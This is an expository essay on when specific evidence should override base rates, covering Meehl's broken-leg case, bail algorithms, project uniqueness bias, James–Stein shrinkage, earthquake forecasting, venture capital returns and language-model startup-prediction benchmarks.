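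Meehl filled in the details in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). A sociologist has a formula, built from 500 cases and tested on 250 more, that gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema. Nobody in either group had a broken leg, so the sociologist has no data on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema, and the formula could not take broken legs into account. (An event that never turns up in 750 cases probably has a rate below 3/750, or 0.4%.) But people have plenty of experience with injuries that make it hard to move around, such as a broken leg, and with activities that require moving around, such as going to the cinema.

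The override is legitimate because the fact is rare, people already know its effect, and the formula does not include it. Rarity explains how a good formula could have missed the fact. If one person in five had a broken leg, the sociologist would have seen the effect in the data and added a term for it. Rarity alone is not enough, because most unusual facts, such as Professor X buying a green hat this morning, make no difference to the prediction. Adjusting for a fact that the formula already includes would count it twice. If the formula uses the professor's age, the fact that he is 80 is no reason to lower the 90%.

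Even this override depends on past cases of people with immobilizing injuries. That class is far more informative about tonight than the class of professors with similar habits.

When a formula gives a yes-or-no prediction, overriding it means predicting the opposite, so the override is right only when the formula is wrong. A formula with 90% accuracy is right nine times for every time it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a reason for overriding it improves accuracy only if the reason is more than nine times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its correct predictions. For a formula with 70% accuracy, the reason must be more than about 2.3 times as common. A broken leg easily exceeds both thresholds, but the reasons people use in practice often don't.

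### Why people see too many broken legs

Meehl mainly compared expert judgment with simple formulas, and the formulas have mostly done better. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his 1996 preface, which reports that at most 5% of 136 studies from many fields favored the clinicians. But these studies generally compared the expert's judgment with the formula's answer, whereas the broken-leg argument is about an expert who has the formula's answer and can change it.

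*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes tests in which people saw a statistical rule's answer and could override it. In one, a rule based on intelligence-test scores correctly determined whether new patients had progressive brain dysfunction 83% of the time. Experienced clinicians working from the same scores were right 58% of the time, or 75% when they also saw the rule's answer. For every 100 patients, they wrongly overrode the rule eight more times than they correctly overrode it. In another test, judges used a personality questionnaire to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and a simple rule was right 70% of the time. The judges saw the rule's answers and knew how accurate it was, but every one of them would have done better by always following it.

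Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. They thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might beat it, but said that nobody had tested this properly. The tests behind their conclusion gave clinicians little chance to notice a broken leg, because the clinicians worked from the same scores as the formula. A fairer test would use experts who have information that the formula lacks.

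*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm used factors such as age, criminal history and pending charges to score each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest), and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the score and a report containing facts the algorithm did not use, such as where the defendant lived and whether court staff had noted a threat to a witness. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

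Those overrides are hard to evaluate because a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a new offense outside. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so their results show roughly how the whole group behaves. Extrapolating across judges to a release rate of 100% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. Repeating this for different score cutoffs gives the misconduct rate that the algorithm alone would have produced at any release rate. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge would not look worse just for preferring to release more people.

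On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The second estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so it is less certain than it sounds that "most" judges were worse than random. But the overall picture is bad. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate if the judges had released everyone is 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures together imply a rate of only about 9% among the people they kept in jail. (This is a shaky number. A standard error of one point on the 14.7% turns into about six points here.)

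The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they were not just lucky. Angelova and colleagues estimated each judge's performance separately in the first and second halves of their cases, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, so they seem to have made better use of the facts that only the judges could see. In a survey, they reported paying more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

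The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predicted a lot. So they missed some facts that justified departing from the base rate, as well as acting on some that didn't. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

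Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges the court could trust to override the algorithm. The only clear predictor was past work in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be among them. A judge's measured record did predict later performance, so a court that tracks it could let some judges override the algorithm more freely than others. Finding such judges would get harder as the algorithms improved, since the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when a more sophisticated one was used.

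### Managers who think their project is unique

A person can also reject the reference class by claiming that nothing in it resembles the case at hand. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied this among managers of IT projects. They contacted 365 organizations, and 34 supplied written records of estimated and actual performance. The researchers then interviewed the leaders of 219 completed projects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that "This project is unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects."

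Cost data were available for 167 of the projects. Each extra point on the scale of perceived uniqueness was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun, so projects rated 10 had overruns about 45 points higher than projects rated 1. The 95% confidence interval for one point is 1.1 to 8.7, so the difference between the ends of the scale could be anywhere from about 10 to 78 points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) at 1% for projects rated 1 and 37% for those rated 10, although their published regression coefficients give about 30% for the latter. Schedule overruns and benefit shortfalls showed no significant relationship with perceived uniqueness, perhaps because there were fewer data.

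To check whether the projects were really unique, the researchers took the 59 with a score of at least 7 and looked for earlier or simultaneous projects with a similar scope. They found some for every one. In one case, a manager in the Czech Republic gave the highest possible score to the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company was already running at nearly 1,000 other locations. The project was unique only because it was the first in the Czech Republic, and the manager could have learned a lot from the other installations.

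Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. Their data can't show this, because if none of the projects was unique, actual uniqueness didn't vary and nothing could correlate with it. They also set a very demanding standard, arguing that even the Apollo program was not truly unique because hundreds of earlier spaceflights had supplied the knowledge it needed. A project can fall short of that standard and still be quite unlike most of its class, which a forecaster would want to know.

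The managers do seem to have noticed something about their projects, because high scores went with complex internal processing, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements, all plausible reasons for a project to go wrong. If so, managers who feel that their project is unlike the others should expect it to cost *more* than the class average suggests. Their mistake was to treat the feeling as a reason to ignore the class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit they cannot statistically rule out another explanation. They interviewed managers after the projects had finished, and someone who has just gone far over budget may decide that the project was one of a kind. Asking managers before the work starts would settle this.

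A reference class that fits badly can still supply a useful limit. Flyvbjerg once told a Swedish official that he couldn't help estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, because almost nobody had carried out a planned decommissioning before. The official had noticed that consultants put the risk of cost overruns below Flyvbjerg's figures for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for a much longer and less familiar job. The government adopted the official's proposal to use the record of transport projects as a minimum, and could raise the estimate as evidence came in.

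Sometimes the data support a claim that a case is different. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT projects with 22 other project types and found that IT had the highest cost risk, mainly because of extreme overruns. An IT manager who says that IT is unlike bridge building is therefore right, but the difference is a reason to forecast a higher cost risk.

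### Shrinkage and the case of Roberto Clemente

Broken legs are all-or-nothing. More often a case has an unusual record of its own, and the question is how far to trust that record over the average of the class. Statisticians call the compromise *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate toward the group mean. In a famous example, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 baseball players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of the year. (A batting average is hits divided by official times at bat, so .400 means 40%.)

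The obvious prediction is that each player will continue as he began. But 45 at-bats is a small sample, and a lucky start looks just like a skillful one. Efron and Morris first converted each average to a scale on which luck has a variance of about 1. Call the result X_i for player i, let X̄ be the mean of the group and k the number of players. Their version of the James–Stein estimator is

estimate for player i = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (X_i − X̄), where V = Σ (X_i − X̄)².

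V measures how spread out the players' early averages are. If all 18 players were equally good, luck alone would make V about 17 on average. It was actually about 19, so most of the spread was probably luck. The factor in front of the last term is 1 − 15/19, or about 0.21, so each player's estimate keeps only about a fifth of his distance from the mean. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive estimates, but here the multiplier is calculated from the data, without guessing how well early averages predict later ones.

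Shrinkage cut the total squared error on the converted scale from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5, and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. Under the method's assumptions (independent, normally distributed errors of equal size), shrinkage has a lower expected total error than the raw averages *whatever* the players' true abilities are, provided there are at least four players. Information about the other 17 players helps to predict the eighteenth. Efron (2010) calls such information "indirect evidence", meaning that it is useful but has no obvious direct application to the question.

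Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group, was one of the three players whose estimates got worse. He started the season batting .400, and the formula lowered his estimate to .290. He hit .346 the rest of the season. His raw average was 54 thousandths too high and the formula's estimate was 56 thousandths too low, so the loss in accuracy was tiny. But the formula made a clear star look only slightly better than the other players in the group.

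The guarantee covers the total error, not the error for any particular player. In a group of this size, the expected squared error for a single unusual player can be more than four times that of his raw average. A league that wants good predictions for all 18 players should still shrink their averages, but someone who is about to sign Clemente gets no benefit from better predictions for the other 17.

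Efron and Morris addressed this with a "limited translation" estimator, which follows the James–Stein formula but never moves a player's estimate more than a fixed distance from his own record. One version sets the limit at 0.68 standard deviations of luck, whereas the full formula moved Clemente's estimate by about 1.5. In theory, this version keeps 80% of the error reduction from shrinkage and cuts the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where the raw average's error is 1. The table shows the seven players whose estimates the limit changes.

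| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Estimate with the limit | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .281 | .308 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .242 | .285 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

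The limit nearly eliminates the error for Clemente and helps Alvis, who was a weak hitter that year, but it makes the other five estimates worse. Thurman Munson's estimate worsens most, because he started very badly and then hit .316, and the limit keeps his estimate closer to the bad start. Overall, the improvement over the raw averages falls from a factor of 3.50 to 3.01. A looser limit, which puts Clemente at .334, does slightly better than full shrinkage in this sample, with a factor of 3.91, but 18 players provide only weak evidence about which limit to choose in general.

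A cap of this kind makes sense for someone who expects a few real outliers but can't tell which they are. Efron and Morris could tell that Clemente was one because, as they noted, his performance in other years had already shown him to be exceptionally good. His record is close to a broken-leg fact because few players had one like it, everyone knew what it meant, and the formula used only the 45 at-bats. The original James–Stein formula allows a separate starting guess for each player, so a forecaster could pull Clemente toward his own past average and keep the same starting guess for the others. The cap, by contrast, has to protect everyone with an extreme start, including players who were merely lucky or unlucky.

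The .400 start was much weaker evidence than it looks. If all 18 players had been equally good, with a true average of .265 (the group's mean over the first 45 at-bats), luck would have given each player's average a standard deviation of about .066. The best of the 18 would typically have hit about .385, or 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, by luck alone.

### Strong evidence that leaves a probability low

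People sometimes argue as though evidence must either override the base rate or fail to. Earthquake forecasting shows why this is a false choice. Seismologists use the term *probability gain* for the ratio between the probability of an earthquake after some piece of evidence and the long-run probability:

probability after the evidence = long-run probability × gain.

Earthquakes cluster, so each one temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. According to Jordan (2010), in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, methods based on recent seismic activity can therefore sometimes put the short-term probability of an earthquake at 100 to 1,000 times the long-term rate, though few fields have case-specific evidence this strong.

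Yet the long-run probability of a large earthquake on any one day is so small that multiplying it by the gain usually gives a small probability too. The long-run figure for L'Aquila is 0.002% a day, or 1 in 50,000. A gain of 100 raises it to 0.2%, and if that lasted a week, the chance of a large earthquake during the week would be about 1.4%. A gain of 1,000 raises the daily figure to 2%, and 98 such days out of 100 would still pass without a large earthquake. An even chance on a given day would take a gain of 25,000. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of Jordan's commission on L'Aquila, noted that short-term probabilities can vary over orders of magnitude while typically staying below 1% a day.

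The broken leg justified overriding the base rate because the odds in favor of the cinema were only 9 to 1 and the injury almost certainly ruled out going. The odds against an earthquake are 50,000 to 1, and most seismic swarms end without one. A swarm can therefore raise the risk a hundredfold while an earthquake tomorrow remains very unlikely.

A swarm should override the base rate as the estimate of probability. Somebody who still says 0.002% during a swarm with a gain of 100 is wrong by a factor of 100. But the answer to "Will there be a large earthquake tomorrow?" is still no. Whether the swarm should change what people do depends on the cost/loss threshold. Jordan and colleagues recommended that authorities also consider less tangible benefits, such as psychological preparedness, when they set this threshold. If officials set it beforehand, they don't have to decide in the middle of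 a swarm whether this one feels different.

Italy later built a system that makes routine forecasts for the whole country. The system was still in testing when KQED's *New Generation Earthquake Forecasting Swings Into Operation in Italy* described it. Routine forecasts also allow the continuous testing that Jordan's commission had called for.

### When the fact that someone noticed a case is evidence

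People usually ask for a forecast because something about a case caught their attention, so the case is not a random member of its class. The base rate for the whole class will be wrong for that case, even if the forecaster knows nothing else about it.

Suppose that 10,000 patients see their family doctors about a headache and 10 of them have a brain tumor. The base rate is 0.1%. The doctors refer 200 of these patients to a neurologist because something seemed odd, and the 200 include 8 of the 10 with tumors. A referred patient therefore has a 4% chance of a tumor, 40 times the base rate. The neurologist can work this out before reading a single note, because the referral is itself evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of tumor patients whom the doctors refer divided by the share of other patients whom they refer:

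(8/10) / (192/9,990) ≈ 42.

It is correct that only one headache in a thousand comes from a tumor, but that rate describes headaches in general, not those of patients referred to the neurologist. The same objection applies whenever someone judges a carefully selected case by the rate for the unselected group. The objection has limits, though, because even in this example, where the doctors are very good at spotting trouble, 96% of the referred patients don't have a tumor.

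The evidence is also easy to count twice. Suppose the doctors referred these patients because their headaches were worse in the morning. The neurologist starts from 4%, notices that the patient's headache is worse in the morning, and multiplies the odds by 42 again, which gives a 64% chance of a tumor. But the referral and the symptom are the same piece of evidence, so the right answer is still 4%. Only something the family doctor did not know or use, such as a scan, should change the estimate. Meehl's requirement that the fact must not already be in the prediction applies here too.

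Attention to a case isn't evidence that it's unusual if ordinary cases attract attention just as easily. If the doctors had referred whichever patients complained the loudest, and patients with tumors complained no louder than the rest, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the chance of a tumor would still be 0.1%. Many claims that a case is special have the same problem. About one in five of the IT managers gave their project a score above 7 for uniqueness. A manager's claim that a project is unique therefore does little to distinguish it from others, particularly since, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out, calling a project new and unique helps attract funding.

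A high score can mislead when people notice a case because it scored highest on some measure. If somebody looks through 1,000 ordinary cases whose scores vary by chance, the highest will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That score would be remarkable for a case picked at random, but it is expected for the highest of 1,000. The highest score also tends to be inflated, because cases come out on top partly by being overestimated.

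Bidders for an oil lease each estimate what it is worth, and the one who most overestimates it tends to win and can lose money as a result. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. According to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders earned part of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further off than the highest of a few. Bidders can guard against this by asking, before they bid, what winning would imply about their estimate. An investor can ask the same question about the most exciting proposal in a pile of 1,000.

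To treat attention as evidence, one needs to know roughly how many cases somebody looked at and what made this one stand out. Both are on record for Clemente. Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, recounts that Efron and Morris wanted to start with an extreme performer, chose Clemente, and then found 17 other players with exactly 45 at-bats. If they had simply taken the highest average in the newspaper, his selection would have been no evidence of his ability beyond the .400 itself, and shrinking that average heavily would have been sensible. But they wanted a player whose true ability was extreme, and they knew from earlier seasons that his was. A reader who had never heard of Roberto Clemente, and knew only how they had picked him, would have had good reason to bet that he would beat .290.

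## Startups: most fail, and a few account for most of the returns

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies aiming to grow very fast. Most of these companies fail, but a fund can still do well because a rare success may return a hundred times what the fund invested. The forecast "this startup will fail" is usually right, but a fund that always acted on it would never invest.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that about 55% of American startups funded by venture investors ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the total return.

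*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) breaks returns down by stage. Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, B, C and so on. The data cover 8,603 rounds between 2006 and 2015 in American startups whose investors had a final result by the end of 2019. Nearly half of the rounds returned nothing. In seed rounds, even the 75th percentile was zero, and the 99th percentile was 125 times the stake. In Series C and later rounds, the median was 0.3 times the stake and the 99th percentile was 20 times.

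So someone who predicted that each seed investment would return nothing would have been right at least 75% of the time. But if they had invested an equal amount in every one of these rounds, the best 1% alone would have returned at least 1.25 times the total invested.

These figures are probably less exact than they look. The return was missing for more than half of the rounds in the original data, and total failures and large public offerings are easier to price than quiet sales, so both extremes may be overrepresented. But the data also leave out companies that were still private at the end of 2019, including Airbnb.

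### Succeeding and succeeding really big

Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds very young startups in batches. In *Black Swan Farming* (2012), he reported that its companies were worth about $10 billion in total, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three quarters of that. He concluded that at most one company in each batch would matter much to the returns.

An investor in this position should care about the chance that a company succeeds "really big", which is not a fixed fraction of the chance that it succeeds at all. Suppose a polished team has a 40% chance of returning 3 times the investment and a 0.1% chance of returning 1,000 times. Some 19-year-olds with a strange idea have a 5% chance of the first and a 0.5% chance of the second. (These figures are invented.) The expected returns per dollar are

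polished team: 0.4 × 3 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.2

19-year-olds: 0.05 × 3 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.15

The 19-year-olds are the better investment, even though they fail 94.5% of the time and the polished team fails only 60% of the time. An investor who ranked the two teams by their probability of failure would choose the wrong one, even if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

Graham also thinks that the best startup ideas look bad at first, since somebody would already have taken an obviously good one. Facebook sounded "lame" to him when he first heard of it. This is plausible, but a few remembered successes are weak evidence for it, and Graham admits that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. Looking bad counts in a startup's favor only if future giants look bad more often than other startups do.

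Acting on this reasoning is hard even for someone who believes it. It took at least two years to see which startups were the big winners, and the only result Graham could measure quickly was how many raised money after presenting to investors. In the one batch he checked, 33 of the 35 that tried had succeeded. He estimated that the right fundraising success rate for a fund able to take as much risk as his was about 30%, but said that such a batch would look like a disaster to everyone, including himself.

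### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for outcomes like these is the Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the fraction of cases larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest possible value and α controls how quickly large values become rarer. Doubling x divides the fraction of cases above x by 2^α. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

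How much of the total do the largest cases hold? To be in the top fraction q, a case must exceed x_q = m × q^(−1/α). The cases above x_q follow a Pareto distribution too, with x_q as the new minimum, so their mean is αx_q/(α − 1). Their share of the total is their number times their mean, divided by the overall mean:

share of the top q = q × x_q/m = q^((α − 1)/α).

| α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Increase in sample size needed to halve the error in the average |
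|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% | about 2,000 times |
| 1.3 | 35% | 59% | about 20 times |
| 1.7 | 15% | 39% | about 5 times |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | a little over 4 times |

In Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, the top 6% of investments produced about half of the total return, which corresponds to an α of about 1.3. Venture returns cannot follow the formula exactly because many are zero, but it describes the concentration at the top reasonably well.

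The last column shows why averages are unreliable when α is close to 1. In ordinary data, four times as many cases halve the typical error in the sample average. In a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−(α − 1)/α), where n is the number of cases. For α = 1.1 the exponent is −1/11, so halving the error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as many cases.

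A sample usually contains too few of the rare cases that account for most of the returns, and occasionally too many. With α = 1.1, the true mean is 11m. In a random sample of 100 cases, the chance that none comes from the top 1% is 0.99^100, or about 37%, in which case the sample average will be only about 3.8m. A sample that includes an extremely large case can be just as wrong in the other direction.

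From 100 independent startups, an investor can estimate a 75% failure rate to within about four percentage points (one standard error). But the investor wants to know the average return, and may learn almost nothing about it from the same 100 startups, because a few startups account for most of the returns. A fund with an excellent record might be good at finding very successful startups, or it might have found one by luck.

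### How much can be known when a company starts

Some facts known when a company is founded help predict whether it will succeed. In *Where Is Silicon Valley?*, Guzman and Stern (2015) used Californian business registrations to estimate each new company's chance of going public or being acquired within six years. Their model included whether the company registered in Delaware, sought a patent or trademark, or carried its founder's name (which lowered the estimate). When they tested the model on companies they had not used to build it, roughly half of the successes were among the 1% with the highest estimates.

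That is a large improvement on the base rate, but most of the top 1% still fail. If 1 company in 1,000 succeeds, a group that contains 1% of the companies and half of the successes has a success rate of 5%. A venture fund would also gain less from the model than this improvement suggests. Founders who intend to raise venture capital often register in Delaware because investors prefer it, so the model partly separates startups that aim to become very large from restaurants and plumbers. A startup's application to a fund already provides much of that information, as a referral does for a neurologist.

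Predictions within a group of serious applicants are much weaker. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard*, studied a large business-plan competition in Nigeria. The judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. The entrepreneur's age, gender and ability and the type of business had some predictive power, but machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models, and every method predicted poorly. The competition had already screened out many applicants, which would weaken any correlation among those who remained.

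Experts seem to judge startups better in some industries than in others. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied how experienced mentors at MIT rated short descriptions of more than 500 ventures. The ventures they rated highly were more likely to reach the market in fields that depend on research, such as life sciences and hardware, but not in consumer web and software businesses. The reason may be that an expert can check whether a medical device is likely to work, but not whether millions of people will want a new app.

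Professional investors also have some skill. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, analyzed over 8,000 potential deals at one early-stage fund. The startups the fund investigated more thoroughly did better afterwards, but only 13% of those it backed went on to raise more than $25 million. The fund's opinion of the team predicted whether a startup would get its first funding, whereas its opinion of the market and the product better predicted long-term success.

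Lyonnet and Stern (2022), in *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, used machine learning on French administrative data to show that investors backed some companies that could be predicted to do badly and passed over others that could be predicted to do well. The investors favored founders with traits typical of the most successful entrepreneurs. This resembles the mistake people made when they took Tom W., the orderly graduate student, for a computer scientist. A trait that is common among great founders can still be a poor reason to invest if thousands of unsuccessful founders share it.

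*Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* suggests that these errors are hard to remove, though better procedures might reduce them. It followed an accelerator (a program that funds and trains startups) through three ways of choosing among 3,580 submissions and found that both kinds of error persisted.

### Language models that pick founders

High accuracy means little in predicting startup outcomes. *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists earlier machine-learning studies, including one by Arroyo and colleagues whose model was 82% accurate overall. The model identified 95% of the startups that would have no notable event, but only 3% of those that would be acquired and very few of those that would go public.

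More useful measures are *precision*, the share of a forecaster's picks that succeed, and *recall*, the share of all successes that the forecaster picks. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) used both to test nine language models on anonymized profiles of 9,000 American founders. A founder counted as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or went public or was acquired at a value above that. By this standard 810 founders, or 9%, succeeded. The real base rate is about 1.9%, but the researchers used a higher share of successes in the dataset to make the results more stable.

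Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a model's picks will be right less often in practice than on this test. Bayes' rule gives a rough conversion. The founders GPT-4o picked succeeded 29.1% of the time, against a base rate of 9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.15. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same ratio gives 7.4%. The table applies this to four of the models.

| Model | Precision with 9% successes | Recall | Implied precision with 1.9% successes |
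|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |

Chen and colleagues put the success rate of Y Combinator's picks at 3.2% and that of leading venture firms at 5.6%. Several of the models scored higher, but the comparison is doubtful. Human investors choose only among the startups that approach them and must compete to invest in the best ones. The test also leaves out companies with middling results, such as one sold for $50 million, which a real investor would have to tell apart from the winners. Finally, most of the founders started their companies between 2010 and 2018, so the training data of later models may show which industries boomed, even if the models cannot identify the founders.

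Models could also identify some of the founders. When Chen and colleagues hid only the founders' names, GPT-4o's precision rose to 45.8%, and they suspect this was mainly because the model recognized people. After they fully anonymized the data, another model with web search could still name 15% of a sample of successful founders.

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision because it picked very few founders. Its results on the six parts of the dataset imply that it picked 42, of whom 24 succeeded, and missed the other 786 successes. The benchmark's main score weights precision more heavily than recall, on the grounds that backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success. Graham's reasoning implies that missing a success costs more. If a success returned 125 times the stake and everything else returned nothing, an investor would break even with a precision of 0.8%, less than half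 the base rate. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) uses the same score for its own startup-screening tool but more cautiously calls the weighting a policy choice.

Precision helps an investor with limited money choose among startups, but it doesn't reflect the price of a stake. If every fund can see that a founder is promising, the founder can ask for more money in return for a smaller stake.

Later work suggests that founders' careers contain only a little information about who will succeed. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, built a statistical model from 28 features of the VCBench profiles and tested it on 4,500 founders whose data had not been used to build it. The model picked 224 founders, of whom 73 (about 33%) succeeded, and missed 332 others who succeeded. Most of its predictive power came from whether the founder had previously sold a company or taken one public. In the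 training data, 22.8% of founders with one such exit succeeded, as did 60% of those with two.

But 84% of the successful founders had no previous exit, and Ihlamur found almost nothing that distinguished them from the founders who failed. More than 120 experiments, some using a language model to extract more features from the profiles, did little to change this. Ihlamur concluded that the limit comes from the data, which contain nothing about the idea, the market or the rest of the team. Other systems have scored somewhat higher on the same benchmark, so Ihlamur's result isn't quite the best possible. The benchmark counts a $600 million sale and another Airbnb as the same success, so it can't show whether anyone can identify the companies that will become very large.

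### Letting one partner decide

A fund that can't reliably identify the giants can still avoid systematically rejecting them. Partners in a venture firm usually decide together, but not always by majority vote. Malenko and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms and received answers from 35. For seed investments, 60% let a single partner, the "champion", approve a deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a champion approve a deal unless somebody vetoed it. The share using a champion rule fell to 20% for the next stage of investment, and was lower still for mature companies. *Catching outliers*, a later version of their paper accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, reports that the firms said they used the rule to catch outliers.

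Their model explains why this might work. A project's value is the sum of many independent characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers:

V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M.

Each partner can judge only one characteristic. The best voting rule then depends on how a project comes to have an exceptionally high total.

If a project is scored on two characteristics and each score follows a normal distribution, a total of 6 standard deviations is about 8,000 times as likely to come from two scores of 3 as from a 6 and a 0 (comparing probability densities). Most partners will like a project with two high scores, so a majority vote will select it. If the scores instead follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.7, a total of 100 is about 6,000 times as likely to come from a 99 and a 1 as from two 50s. A typical project with a very high total is then superb in one respect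 and ordinary in the others, so most partners will see nothing special and vote against it.

Malenko and colleagues illustrated the effect with a fund of five partners who can see 5 of a project's 20 characteristics. They used the same α of 1.7 and assumed that half of all projects fail whatever their quality. In a portfolio of 25 investments, the chance that at least one returned ten times the stake was 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority vote and 15% when all five partners had to agree.

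The example shows that the rule could matter a lot, but the size of the gap depends on the assumptions. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that treating the partners' information as independent exaggerates the gap. They also have no direct evidence that the *information* is heavy-tailed, only that the returns are. A company could become a giant through luck or good management long after the vote, in which case no partner would have seen anything exceptional.

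There is a little direct evidence on how the rule performs. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal scores of a large American accelerator that chose startups by their average score. If the accelerator had ranked them by their highest single score instead, 48 of the startups it admitted would have lost their places to 63 others. The 48 consensus picks were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business than the 63 champion picks, but the champion picks had valuations about 46% higher where a valuation was available.

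The second result is shaky, since it rests on 79 startups and is significant only at the 10% level. Startups that never raised money again may have no recent valuation, which would make the riskier group look better than it was. But the accelerator had funded and trained only the consensus picks, which may explain part of their better survival. Even if both results are right, a higher typical valuation doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of finding an Airbnb.

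A champion rule also gives the most power to whoever is most enthusiastic, and that person may be enthusiastic for bad reasons. When the accelerator's judges scored written applications alone, they gave scores 8% to 11% higher to startups whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or education. The effect disappeared after group interviews and discussion. Malenko and colleagues show that the rule stops working if partners care too much about their own pet projects. Even when partners are honest, the highest of several scores is more likely than the average to be an overestimate, as was the case with winning bids for oil leases.

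Voters may also offset the rule's effect by becoming more cautious. The venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson noticed that it was turning down companies that later succeeded, and changed its rules so that one vote was enough to invest. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, reports that the partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke found the same tendency in an experiment. This caution is partly reasonable, because someone whose vote alone commits the firm's money should want to be surer, but it means a fund cannot predict the effect of a new rule from old votes.

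### The founder has only one bet

All of this advice is for an investor with many bets. If a fund backs 200 teams like Graham's 19-year-olds, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of returning 1,000 times the stake, the fund has a 63% chance of at least one such success. One would repay all 200 stakes five times over. The chance of getting one is lower if the companies all depend on the same boom. But a founder can run only one company at a time. If the polished team switched to the riskier plan, the investor's expected return would more than double, but the team's chance of failure would rise from 60% to 94.5%.

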